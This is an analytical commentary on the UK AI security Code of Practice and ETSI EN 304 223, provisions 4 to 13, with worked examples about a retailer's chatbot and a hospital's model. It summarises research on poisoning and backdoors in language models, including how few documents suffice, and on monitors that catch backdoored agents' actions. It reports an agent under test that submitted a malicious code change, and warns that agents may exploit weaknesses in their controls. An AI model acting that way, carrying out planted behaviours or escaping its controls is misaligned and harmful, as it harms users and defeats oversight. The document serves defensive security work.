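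Neither DSIT nor ETSI explains in the text why only 4.3 is a requirement. Making 4.1 and 4.2 mandatory would probably have ruled out many useful systems. A spam filter sorts far more messages than anyone could check, and developers cannot fully explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. Some respondents to the consultation had also found the draft principle too burdensome. These reasons don't apply well to 4.4 and 4.5. Confirming that promised controls exist and writing a list of prohibited uses both take little effort, and DSIT could have required them.

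Provision 4.3 applies "where human oversight is a risk control", meaning that the organisation relies on a person to catch a problem. The retailer does this in the first row of its threat model, where an employee approves replies. Where the provision applies, Developers and/or System Operators shall design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. Telling staff in a handbook to check carefully would not be enough.

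For the email assistant, the design might include a screen that shows the recipient's full address, every attachment and the outside text the assistant has read. Software outside the model would hold the message until the employee approves it, so a manipulated model could not skip the step. To verify the measure, the retailer could plant 20 harmful drafts among ordinary ones and count how many the employees stop. If they stop 12, the approval step reduces the risk, but the retailer still needs other controls. It would also have to repeat the test as volumes grow, because someone who reads 10 drafts a day with care may approve most of 200 without checking them.

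An organisation could avoid 4.3 by leaving human oversight off its list of controls. It would then need something else to control the same risk under 3.1.3, so an assessor should look at what employees do as well as at the list. The "and/or" is also a weakness because the supplier and the retailer could each expect the other to build the approval screen.

### Agents that work for hours

Suppose the retailer lets the assistant run overnight to chase late deliveries. It reads 400 emails, looks up orders, writes to suppliers and rebooks lorries before anyone arrives at work.

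The Code covers AI agents. In May 2026 the NCSC described EN 304 223 as a baseline for all AI systems, including agents, in a blog post that New Business republished. But the text was plainly written with other systems in mind. The standard's definition of an AI system lists content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and mentions actions only in a note to another definition. ETSI's guide defines agentic systems, though none of its example scenarios clearly involves an agent. The closest is a local council's chatbot that handles planning applications.

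The NCSC has since given more specific advice. It contributed to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in five countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace.

Provision 2.6, on limiting permissions, suits agents best. Such limits matter even more for an agent than for a chatbot. The NCSC's advice starts from the same idea but also recommends access "for the shortest time required", with temporary credentials. The overnight assistant may need the lorry-booking system for three minutes at 2 a.m., but under 2.6 the retailer could leave that access open all year.

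Provision 3.1.1 fits less well because it calls for a new threat review when a setting is added or changed. An agent can create sub-agents or combine its tools in an unforeseen way without anyone changing a setting. The retailer would have to consider these possibilities before the first night.

Principle 4 has the largest gap. It is written for a person assessing outputs, but an agent may act faster than anyone can review. Heaton (2026) reports in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that the August advice starts with how much autonomy the agent needs: whether it only suggests actions, acts with a human's approval or acts alone. The news site SC Media UK reports that, for high-risk activities, the NCSC also wants people to be able to intervene in real time and halt the agent immediately. No provision of the Code expressly requires a way to stop a running system. A stop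 button would count as a means of oversight under provision 4.1, but 4.1 is only a recommendation.

The threat may also come from the agent itself. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the August advice warns that an agent could find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around it, and recommends several layers of isolation. In July 2026, an agent under test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. The Code requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, but not for running them. The words "AI system failure" in 2.2 might cover an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, although the Code's scope is security against attack.

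ETSI's planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159, will probably not close these gaps, because ETSI announced it as a document about deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. The joint guidance tells organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. The retailer, for example, can delete a bad draft but may not be able to recall a lorry that has already left. The Code recommends being able to restore the system to a good state, but it has no provision on undoing the system's actions.

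## Secure development: principles 5 to 9

Principles 5 to 9 apply while an organisation builds a system and prepares it for release. Of their 31 provisions, 22 include a requirement and 9 contain only recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, while four of the six on testing are recommendations.

| Principle | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
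| 5, assets | Keep an inventory (5.1); track, authenticate and secure assets (5.2); adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI (5.3); protect sensitive data (5.4); check and clean data and inputs (5.4.1); give confidential data and weights proportionate protection (5.4.2) | Be able to restore a known good state (5.3.1) |
| 6, infrastructure | Review access controls (6.1); protect any API offered to outsiders (6.2); separate the development environment (6.3); publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (6.4); write and test incident and recovery plans (6.5) | Make sure cloud contracts support these measures (6.6) |
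| 7, supply chain | Follow secure software supply chain processes (7.1); justify any use of poorly documented or unsecured models (7.2), control the risks (7.2.1) and share the justification (7.2.2); re-run evaluations on released models (7.3); announce model updates in advance (7.4) | None |
| 8, documentation | Keep an audit trail of the design and maintenance plans (8.1); release hashes (8.1.2); record where public training data came from (8.2) | Share the documentation (8.1); include security-relevant details (8.1.1); record each source's address and the time of collection (8.2.1); log changes to prompts and settings (8.3) |
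| 9, testing | Test before release (9.1) and before deployment (9.2) | Use independent testers (9.2.1); share findings (9.3); check outputs for leaks (9.4) and for unintended influence (9.4.1) |

An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other companies' software sends questions to a model.

### Inventories and backups

The retailer's inventory under 5.1 would list the language model and its version, the old chats used for further training, the system prompt, the document folder, and the order and refund systems. It also has to show how these connect. If a supplier reports that someone tampered with its manuals in March, the retailer can look up which chatbots used those manuals and which model versions were trained on them.

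Backups are less useful against poisoning than against most attacks. After a ransomware attack, a company can usually restore a copy from before the break-in. A poisoned model may have given out a false phone number for months before anyone noticed, so recent backups may be poisoned too. The retailer would have to restore a model trained before the malicious chats arrived, or retrain without them. Both depend on old versions that it may have deleted to save space. A recovery plan for AI should therefore state how long the organisation keeps old models and datasets, but neither 5.3 nor 6.5 mentions this.

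Provision 8.3 only recommends a log of changes to system prompts, which contradicts provision 2.3's requirement that developers keep an audit trail covering prompts. A developer that skips 8.3 because it is optional would probably breach 2.3.

### What a matching hash proves

Under 8.1.2, developers must release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. Suppose the lab from the hospital example publishes its model with a hash made by SHA-256, a common function that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. If the integrator computes the same string from its download, the download is the same file the lab hashed, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

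A matching hash doesn't prove who made the file. An attacker who takes over the lab's download page can replace both the model and the hash, and the integrator's check will still succeed. Getting the hash through a separate channel, such as the contract, makes this harder. A digital signature would be better still. The lab would sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key. The attacker couldn't forge the signature without the secret key. DSIT says the hashes are for verifying "authenticity", but the Code doesn't mention signatures.

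A match does not prove that the model is safe, either. The lab may have trained it on poisoned data, and some model files can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads them. The Guide recommends scanning for such "serialisation attacks" and keeping approved models in an internal store that supplies all live systems. The integrator then checks each file once, and later changes to the lab's page cannot affect the stored copy.

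The retailer cannot check its model against a hash, because it uses the model through an API and never holds the file. It has to trust that the provider is still serving the model the retailer tested last month.

### Rate limits and the cost of copying a model

Under provision 6.2, developers that offer an API to external users must apply controls against attacks made through it. DSIT gives the example of limiting how fast anyone can query the model.

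Suppose an attacker needs a million answers to train a useful copy of a model, and the API answers ten questions a second. Without a daily limit, collecting them takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. With a limit of 1,000 questions a day for each account, it takes one account 1,000 days. But an attacker with 200 accounts needs only five days. At £20 each, the accounts would cost £4,000, far less than the millions that the original model may have cost to train.

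A rate limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain, for example because the developer verifies each customer's identity. A large customer, such as a retailer with 5,000 chats a day, needs a higher limit, and an attacker can pose as one. Even a weak limit slows the attack enough to give the developer a chance to notice 200 new accounts sending similar questions. ETSI also lists rate limiting among the measures that can hinder misuse of a model, such as using it to produce misinformation.

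DSIT adds that rate limits can stop an attacker from rapidly poisoning a model. This applies only to models that learn from what their users type.

### Separate environments

Provision 6.3 requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege, the principle behind the limits on permissions in 2.6. The integrator might keep the hospital's clinic letters on training servers that the live tool cannot reach, and give accounts there only to the engineers who tune the model. Someone who broke into the live tool would not find the letters there. The separation also means that if an engineer installs a malicious software package while experimenting, the package cannot reach the patient records.

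Training data that is not based on public data "shall only be present" in the training and development environments. This wording is too broad. Read literally, it would forbid the hospital from keeping its own clinic letters in its live record system once the integrator had trained a model on them. DSIT presumably meant only the copies collected for training, and an assessor should read the provision that way.

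Separation also cannot keep data out of the live tool once the model has memorised it. A memorised letter, for example, is deployed with the model.

### Why the source address is not enough

The records that provision 8.2 requires are meant to show whether a model was trained on a website that someone later reports as poisoned. Provision 8.2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's web address, and the date and time of collection. Without the date and time, a developer could not tell from the records whether it copied the page before an attacker took over the site, in which case the text is probably clean.

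Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how easily someone can change the images in a training dataset after it has been compiled. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired. Anyone can buy those domains and replace the original images, and people who download the dataset later will get the replacements. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets, one with 400 million images and the other with 700 million.

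Carlini and colleagues then bought some of the expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in the smaller dataset and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

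Carlini and colleagues' second attack shows that even a recorded download date can mislead. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an attacker who edits an article just before Wikipedia copies it gets the edit into the permanent snapshot. The researchers could predict when Wikipedia would copy most articles to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia this way, if Wikipedia did not block the accounts or limit their edits. The snapshots do not record when Wikipedia copied each article, so a developer may check the article's history against the download date instead. If it downloaded the snapshot two weeks later, it will find that the vandalism had gone by then and may wrongly conclude that its copy is clean.

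The researchers propose publishing a hash of each item with the list, so that downloaders can reject anything that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted this, but it can mean discarding much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably only been resized or saved in a new format. A developer that rejected every mismatch would lose 62% of the images it could still download.

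A developer can avoid this problem by hashing its own copy of the data when it collects it. No data is rejected, and the developer has a record of exactly what the model learned from, which it can compare with a poisoned version that someone reports. Keeping the full copy would be better where storage and copyright allow. The Code requires hashes for models but does not mention them for training data, and adding them to 8.2.1 would be an easy improvement.

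There are two other gaps. The "minimum" in 8.2.1 is only a recommendation, so a developer could probably satisfy 8.2 by naming a large public dataset and the month it downloaded the data. And 8.2 covers only data from publicly available sources, which excludes the retailer's old chats even though any member of the public can write in them. The origin of the chats falls under the recommendation in 8.1.1 and the general audit trail in 2.3, and 5.4.1 does require the retailer to check and clean them.

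### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. For the simplest attack, 0.001% was enough. If an attack's success depends on the share, larger models are safer, because they train on more data and an attacker has to plant more text.

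Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. These were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The model would write normally until it reached the phrase and then produce nonsense.

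The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model at the standard amount of data. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

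The experiments suggest that the retailer's hundred thousand honest chats might not cancel out the effect of a few hundred that mention a false helpline number.

But the 250 documents only made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple form of sabotage. An attacker who wants to steal data needs the model to do something more complicated. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of a realistic training process, though they found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Several studies in 2026 examined these questions.

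*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could get the documents into training data by posting comments under web pages. Comment systems appeared on 3.4% of pages sampled from a large public web crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate assumes that the developer does not look specifically for such a campaign.

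Results conflict on whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. It survived all three later training stages in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, that model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

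Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which they had taught to favour one company over another. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Whether a planted behaviour survives probably depends on both the kind of behaviour and the stage at which the attacker plants it, so developers should not count on later training to remove it.

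**Harmful behaviours seem to need more poisoned documents.** The 92.7% result required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a less effective trigger, and the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a model. However, the success rate rose with model size, and all these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

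Two studies of fine-tuning looked at dilution more closely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught a model to take a harmful action alongside the one its user requested. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. The share of poisoned examples made no consistent difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data helped the attack. A model trained only on poisoned examples did not learn the planted behaviour, which was to answer someone called Michael in German. A model trained on 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones did learn it, although 400 poisoned examples were too few.

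These results make the checks required by 5.4.1 look weak for a developer that trains on billions of web pages. A filter that removes 99% of the poison fails if the attacker plants a hundred times as much. The records under 8.2 help only once somebody has reported an attack, and a few hundred comments scattered across the web may never be noticed. Even after a report, deleting the documents from the dataset doesn't remove what the model has learned from them. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, but they consider it more practical to check each of the agent's actions before it runs. The closest provision in the Code is 2.6, which limits permissions.

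The retailer is in a better position because its dataset is small and it knows what belongs in it. It can replace every phone number and web address in the old chats with a placeholder before training. The model then cannot learn a false helpline number, however many chats mention one.

### "Proportionate" protection for model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer. Only provision 5.4.2 mentions weights. Under it, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights could be confidential.

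For most developers this is a sensible rule. A two-person firm with a model that sorts email doesn't need a guarded data centre. The integrator needs stronger protection because its model may have memorised parts of patients' letters, so a thief who steals the weights may also obtain medical details. A lab that publishes its weights doesn't need to keep them secret, but it still has to stop others from tampering with the files.

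The rule leaves much more open to interpretation for a frontier lab. Suppose a lab has withheld a model from the public because the model is unusually good at finding software flaws. "Proportionate" could refer to the lab's own loss if someone steals the model, or to the harm a thief could do with it to hospitals and banks. The harm to others may be far greater, but the lab would not bear most of it. ETSI's guide lists model theft among "privacy attacks", alongside attempts to infer training data. This classification treats theft mainly as a loss of confidential information, which fits the first reading better.

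The provision also doesn't specify which attackers the lab should defend against. Measures that stop an opportunistic criminal may not stop an employee with legitimate access or a foreign intelligence service. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An insider could send it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the lab capped outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at ten megabits per second, the same theft would take about nine days, and the lab might detect it in that time. The cap would also slow legitimate work. A lab could comply with 5.4.2 with or without the cap, provided it could argue that its choice was proportionate.

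There is also no specific duty to tell anyone after a theft. The incident plan under 6.5 might include notification, but the lab decides what goes into the plan. Theft of weights is hard to remedy, because the lab cannot recall a stolen model or force the thief to install an update.

DSIT could have required frontier labs to write down which attackers their protections are meant to stop and why that level of protection is enough. A detailed standard for those labs would hardly have belonged in a baseline meant for every developer, but this requirement would have been much smaller. Provision 7.2 already requires a written justification from an operator that uses a poorly documented model, so it is odd to ask less of a lab that guards one of the most powerful models in the world.

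### Testing before release

Provision 9.1 requires developers to ensure that everything they release to operators or end-users has been tested as part of a security assessment. It sets no pass mark, so a lab could find a serious weakness in a model, release the model anyway and still comply with 9.1. The lab would still have to manage the risk under 3.1 and, under 3.2, warn operators about threats it cannot resolve.

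System Operators must test again before deployment, with support from developers (9.2). Further testing is needed because the developer tested a model, and the operator is about to deploy a system that includes it. A lab could not have known, for example, that a hospital would connect the model to its patient records, or what an instruction hidden in a referral letter might do there. The provision works less well when the developer has released a free model and offers no support.

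The Code recommends using independent testers (9.2.1), which helps because people who build a system tend to test for the attacks they thought of while building it. Requiring everyone to use them would have been expensive, and the consultation had shown that testers are scarce. A reasonable compromise would have been to require them only for systems that handle medical records or move money. The Code doesn't define "independent", so a separate team in the same company might count.

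Provision 7.3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This can reveal that a supplier exaggerated its results or delivered the wrong version, but it is much less likely to reveal a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues simulated a dishonest publisher who releases a tampered model for others to download. Their tampered versions of one model had average scores across 18 standard benchmarks within about half a percentage point of the original's. When the trigger was present, the same versions took the harmful action in at least 99.7% of cases. Checking a hash would not have exposed the tampering either, because the publisher would have computed the hash from the tampered file.

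A monitor that inspected each action before the agent carried it out did work, catching every harmful action and wrongly flagging 1.73% of legitimate ones. The harmful actions in the test were all the same, though, so the monitor might do worse against varied attacks. An integrator that only repeats the publisher's benchmarks can meet 7.3 and still miss the backdoor. It should add tests based on its own tasks and limit what the model can do, in case those tests miss something.

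Provision 9.4 recommends checking that outputs do not let people reconstruct the training data or non-public aspects of the model. The integrator could take 1,000 clinic letters from the training data and 1,000 similar letters that were not in it, give the model the opening lines of each, and count how often it continues with the real text. If it does so for 12 of the training letters and none of the others, it has memorised some of the training letters. The comparison matters because clinic letters contain many stock phrases that a model could guess. A clean result doesn't prove that no other prompt would extract a letter, which may be why DSIT made this a recommendation. For a model trained on medical records it should be a requirement, because the test is easy to run and a leak cannot be undone.

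Provision 9.4.1 recommends a similar check that outputs do not give users "unintended influence over the system". Suppose a customer gets the retailer's chatbot to include computer code in its answer. If an employee later opens the chat and the website runs the code instead of displaying it, the customer may be able to act through the employee's account. The website should treat everything the chatbot writes as plain text, which is how web developers have long dealt with the same problem in comment forms.

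## Deployment, maintenance and end of life: principles 10 to 13

Principles 10 to 13 apply once a system is in use, and principle 13 also covers its retirement. Nine of their 15 provisions include a requirement, and the other six contain only recommendations. ETSI kept the Code's wording in 14 of the 15 when it wrote the European Standard, so the two texts share most of their gaps.

| Principle | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
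|---|---|---|
| 10, communication | Tell End-users where and how the system uses their data (10.1); give them guidance (10.2), including on limitations and likely failures (10.2.1); tell them about security updates (10.2.2) | Support people during and after an incident (10.3) |
| 11, updates | Provide security updates where possible and pass them on (11.1); plan for cases where no update is available (11.1.1) | Treat major updates as new versions and test their security (11.2); help operators evaluate changes (11.3) |
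| 12, monitoring | Log system and user actions (12.1) | Analyse the logs (12.2); monitor internal states (12.3) and performance over time (12.4) |
| 13, disposal | Involve Data Custodians and "securely dispose" of models or training data when transferring or sharing ownership (13.1); involve them and delete data and settings when retiring a system (13.2) | None |

### What users need to know

Under 10.1, the retailer has to tell customers what happens to their chats, including whether employees read them or they are used to train a model. ETSI's guide suggests a new assessment for each new purpose, so a retailer that began keeping chats in January to handle complaints would need another assessment before training a model on them in June.

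After the consultation, DSIT raised the provisions on guidance from recommendations to requirements. ETSI's example of such guidance is a warning that a chatbot may struggle with ambiguous questions, with advice to ask a person about anything important. A retailer would improve security more by publishing its real helpline number and stating that its chatbot never asks for card details, because customers would then have a chance of spotting a manipulated answer.

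ETSI made two small changes here. The Code's introduction to principle 10 says organisations "should also consider" testing before deployment, although provision 9.2 already requires it. ETSI turned this sentence into a note. It also dropped "UK" from the definition of End-users, so the European Standard covers consumers anywhere.

### Four kinds of update

| Change | Example at the retailer | What may go wrong |
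|---|---|---|
| Patch to the surrounding software | A fix for the order lookup | The fix breaks something else, as in any software |
| New filter or system prompt | A sentence asking the chatbot to be more generous | Customers can talk the chatbot into refunds more easily |
| Fine-tuning | Another round of training on recent chats | The model learns from poisoned chats or loses earlier good behaviour |
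| New model | The provider moves to its next model | Prompts and filters written for the old model stop working |

A programmer who patches the order lookup can see which lines changed and test whatever depends on them. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and nobody can tell from the new weights what the model will do differently. According to the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a retrained model may lose correct behaviour and give quite different results near the limits of its competence, so the NCSC advises treating it as a new model.

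Provision 11.2 follows the same reasoning but recommends new security tests only after "major" updates. Neither the Code nor the European Standard defines "major". ETSI's guide gives the example of switching to "a new major version" of a language model, which doesn't help much because it repeats the undefined word. Replacing the model is clearly a major update and correcting a spelling mistake is not, but adding one sentence to a system prompt could be either.

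The retailer could judge an update by its effects instead of its size. It might keep 1,000 test prompts, including 200 attempted injections, and run them automatically after every change. If 4 injections succeeded before the change and 15 succeed after it, the update needs a full security test, even if it only added a short sentence. Any update that gives the chatbot new data or permissions also needs a full test, because the old prompts would not cover them.

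Some of this testing is compulsory anyway. Developers have to test every model they release (9.1), and a retrained model is arguably a new release. Operators have to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (7.3), which would include a replacement model. No provision clearly requires a test when prompts or filters change, although 3.1.1 requires a threat review when a setting changes.

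A full test takes time, which is a problem if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. ETSI's guide suggests releasing updates in stages, with automated tests and a way to return to the previous version.

The retailer also depends on its provider. Provision 11.3 recommends that developers offer previews or versioned APIs, which let a customer stay on a named version of the model until it is ready to move. If the provider replaces the model without warning, the retailer cannot test the new one first or give its own customers the advance notice that provision 7.4 requires.

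### Models that nobody can recall

Suppose the lab in the hospital example publishes a new version of its open-weight model that no longer leaves out allergies. The hospital's tool still uses the old weights. To update it, the integrator would have to download the new version, train it on the clinic letters again, test the result and deliver it. If the integrator has gone out of business, the hospital may have nobody to do this. The lab can take the faulty model off its website, but that leaves existing copies in use, including adapted versions that others have published under new names.

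Provision 11.1 requires updates only "where possible", so the lab does not have to update those copies, though 11.1.1 still requires it to have contingency plans. ETSI's guide suggests recommending sandboxing (isolating the model from other systems) to customers who are stuck on an old version, but this advice helps a hospital only if it hears about the flaw.

ETSI's guide also suggests automatic updates for open models, including their weights. Automatic updates would reach more users, but an attacker who took over the lab's release channel could use them to send out a tampered model. A hospital would be wise to download updates automatically into a test environment and have a person approve each one before it goes live.

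The Code does not require developers to publish a support period, as device manufacturers must, or to share their maintenance plans. If developers published an end date for support, the hospital would at least know when to start looking for a replacement.

### Reading the chatbot's log

Provision 12.1 requires operators to log "system and user actions" so that they can show compliance, investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. It doesn't list what to record. The retailer's log might look like this:

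| Time | Chat | Model version | Document read | Action | Contact details in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | 8841 | June | Returns policy | None | Real helpline |
| 14:03 | 8842 | June | Kettle manual | None | Unknown web address |
| 14:05 | 8843 | June | None | £15 refund | None |
| 14:06 | 8844 | June | None | None | Unknown phone number |

In chat 8842, the chatbot had just read a supplier's manual, so the web address may have come from an instruction hidden in it. In chat 8844, the chatbot had read no document, so the phone number must have come from the customer's message or from the model, which may have invented it or learned it from poisoned chats. If the June version gives the same number to many customers and the May version never did, poisoning is the most likely explanation.

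Drift happens when the data a system receives gradually moves away from the data its developer trained it on. If the retailer starts selling heat pumps, the share of chats that need a human might rise from 8% to 14% over three months without any attack. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) lists attacks, unfamiliar inputs and drift as possible causes of a spike in errors, and warns against relying on the model to detect one. A sudden change just after retraining is more suspicious than a slow one, though an attacker may also work slowly.

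ETSI's guide recommends alerts when failures pass a threshold, but a targeted attack can cause too few failures to reach it. With 5,000 chats a day, an alert set at 1% goes off after 50 bad answers. A backdoor with a rare trigger might affect only three chats a day, or 0.06%. The retailer could catch the first false phone number or web address by comparing every answer with a list of its real ones.

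The guide's advice on drift in chatbots is too lenient. It suggests no action under 12.4 if users' prompts are not used for training, but customers' questions can still change, and so can the provider's model. Following the guide's separate advice to track how often a human has to step in would catch some of these changes.

Analysing the log is only a recommendation (12.2), so an operator could meet every requirement in principle 12 without reading the log. The guide advises operators to analyse logs regularly but leaves them a lot of freedom, because Sotiropoulos defines "regularly" as anything from continuous checks for high risks to annual ones for low risks.

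### Monitoring internal states

Provision 12.3 recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this could help with security. In a language model, these are mainly activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. A provider could record activations for ordinary prompts and for known attacks, then train a small classifier to flag live activations that resemble those from the attacks. The classifier might miss new kinds of attack.

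Keeping all the activations would be expensive. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). If each chat has 500 tokens, the retailer's 5,000 daily chats would produce about 3.3 terabytes a day. A provider would do better to keep only the classifier's score for each chat.

The retailer cannot normally see activations through an API, and ETSI's guide accepts that a chatbot's operator may do nothing here. The guide's more practical example is a simpler model that detects fraud. If the location of a purchase suddenly influences the model's decisions much less, fraudsters may have changed tactics or someone may have tampered with the model.

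### How much of a chat to keep

When DSIT reworded the draft's logging provision, it also removed the condition that logging be "in line with privacy and data protection requirements". ETSI's guide advises a chatbot's operator to log details such as times, session numbers and response times, and to avoid keeping full messages unless it anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting. This protects customers, but a log with only those details would not include the false web address or phone number. The NCSC wants operators to be able to audit inputs and outputs.

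The retailer could compromise by keeping a log like the one above for a year, the period in ETSI's chatbot example, and the full text of chats for 30 days, or longer if a chat triggers an alert. It would lose some evidence of slow attacks, but a year of complete chats would be a tempting target for thieves.

### Helping people after an attack

Suppose the retailer finds that its chatbot gave 60 customers the false helpline number. Provision 10.3 recommends that developers and operators help to contain the harm. The retailer could warn those customers and advise them to call their banks, but only if its records show who received the number and how to contact them.

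DSIT didn't explain why provision 10.3 stayed a recommendation when the provisions on guidance became requirements. Perhaps it was because the duty to help those affected by an incident has no clear limit. The developer of a free model may not know who uses it, and a small firm cannot promise expert help to everyone affected. A narrower requirement to warn the End-users an operator can identify would have avoided most of these difficulties. The Code does not require such a warning, though laws on incident reporting may in some cases.

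DSIT's draft recommended that developers support both End-users and System Operators. The final text has developers and operators support End-users and Affected Entities, so it no longer recommends that a developer help an operator during an incident. The retailer may need its model provider's help to trace the false number, so its contract should require that help.

### What a model keeps after its data is gone

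DSIT added principle 13 after the consultation, but the NCSC had already included decommissioning in its 2022 principles. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) also included secure disposal of data and models in its guidelines, according to its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

A retired system can still cause harm. If the retailer replaces its chatbot but forgets to cancel the old one's access to the refund system, someone who finds the old chatbot's web address may be able to use that access. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on AI systems that handle personal data, recommends listing everything that feeds a system or depends on it before switching it off. It also warns that deleting a file may leave copies in backups. One solution is to encrypt the data from the start and destroy the keys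 when the system is retired.

Provision 13.2 requires the secure deletion of "applicable data and configuration details" but does not expressly mention the model. This omission is serious because deleting a dataset does not undo the training. If the integrator deletes the clinic letters, its model may still output a letter it memorised or reveal that a particular patient's letter was in the training data. Any backdoor planted through the letters also remains. The course chapter advises treating an archived or transferred model as carefully as the raw personal data, unless someone has thoroughly checked it for privacy.

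The most reliable remedy is to train a new model without the unwanted data. The integrator could do this by starting again from the lab's original model. For the lab, retraining from scratch may cost too much, and the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt the software around it. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. According to the chapter, the European Data Protection Board wants organisations to consider such techniques despite the technical difficulties.

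Organisations can also delete too much. ETSI's guide tells a retailer that operates a chatbot to delete all conversation logs when it retires the chatbot. The retailer would then be unable to investigate a fraud that a customer reports two months later. A developer that deletes its training data cannot search it after a report of poisoning, unless it has kept hashes and a list of sources. The word "applicable" in 13.2 probably allows organisations to keep such records for a fixed period.

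Both provisions of principle 13 require Data Custodians to be involved, and the guide suggests that they approve or verify deletions. This is difficult when an outside provider holds the data. The retailer's custodian cannot inspect the provider's servers and may have to settle for written confirmation.

### Disposing of a model by sharing it

Under provision 13.1, an organisation that decides "to transfer or share ownership" of training data or a model has to "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, this would require a lab to destroy a model if it agreed to share ownership of it with a university.

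TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* puts disposal after the transfer, which suggests that the previous owner deletes its own copy. That reading fits an outright sale but not shared ownership. "Dispose of" can also mean "sell" or "hand over", and ETSI's guide has examples of "securely transferring or deleting" data and models. The most sensible reading is that organisations should hand the assets over securely and delete any copies they have no right or reason to keep. Publishing open weights probably doesn't count as a transfer, because a licence to use a model doesn't confer ownership.

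The Code's explanation of 13.1 is garbled too. It says that disposal "will protect AI security issues" that may pass from one system to another. The Technical Specification (ETSI, 2025) corrects this to say that disposal protects AI *against* such issues, but keeps the word "dispose". The corrected explanation still doesn't fit the duty. If the retailer sells its model to another shop and deletes its own copy, the buyer still gets any backdoor in the model and any customer addresses it has memorised. A list of known flaws, security test results and a record of the training data would protect the buyer better, but 13.1 doesn't require any of them.

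## ETSI's work on securing AI since 2019

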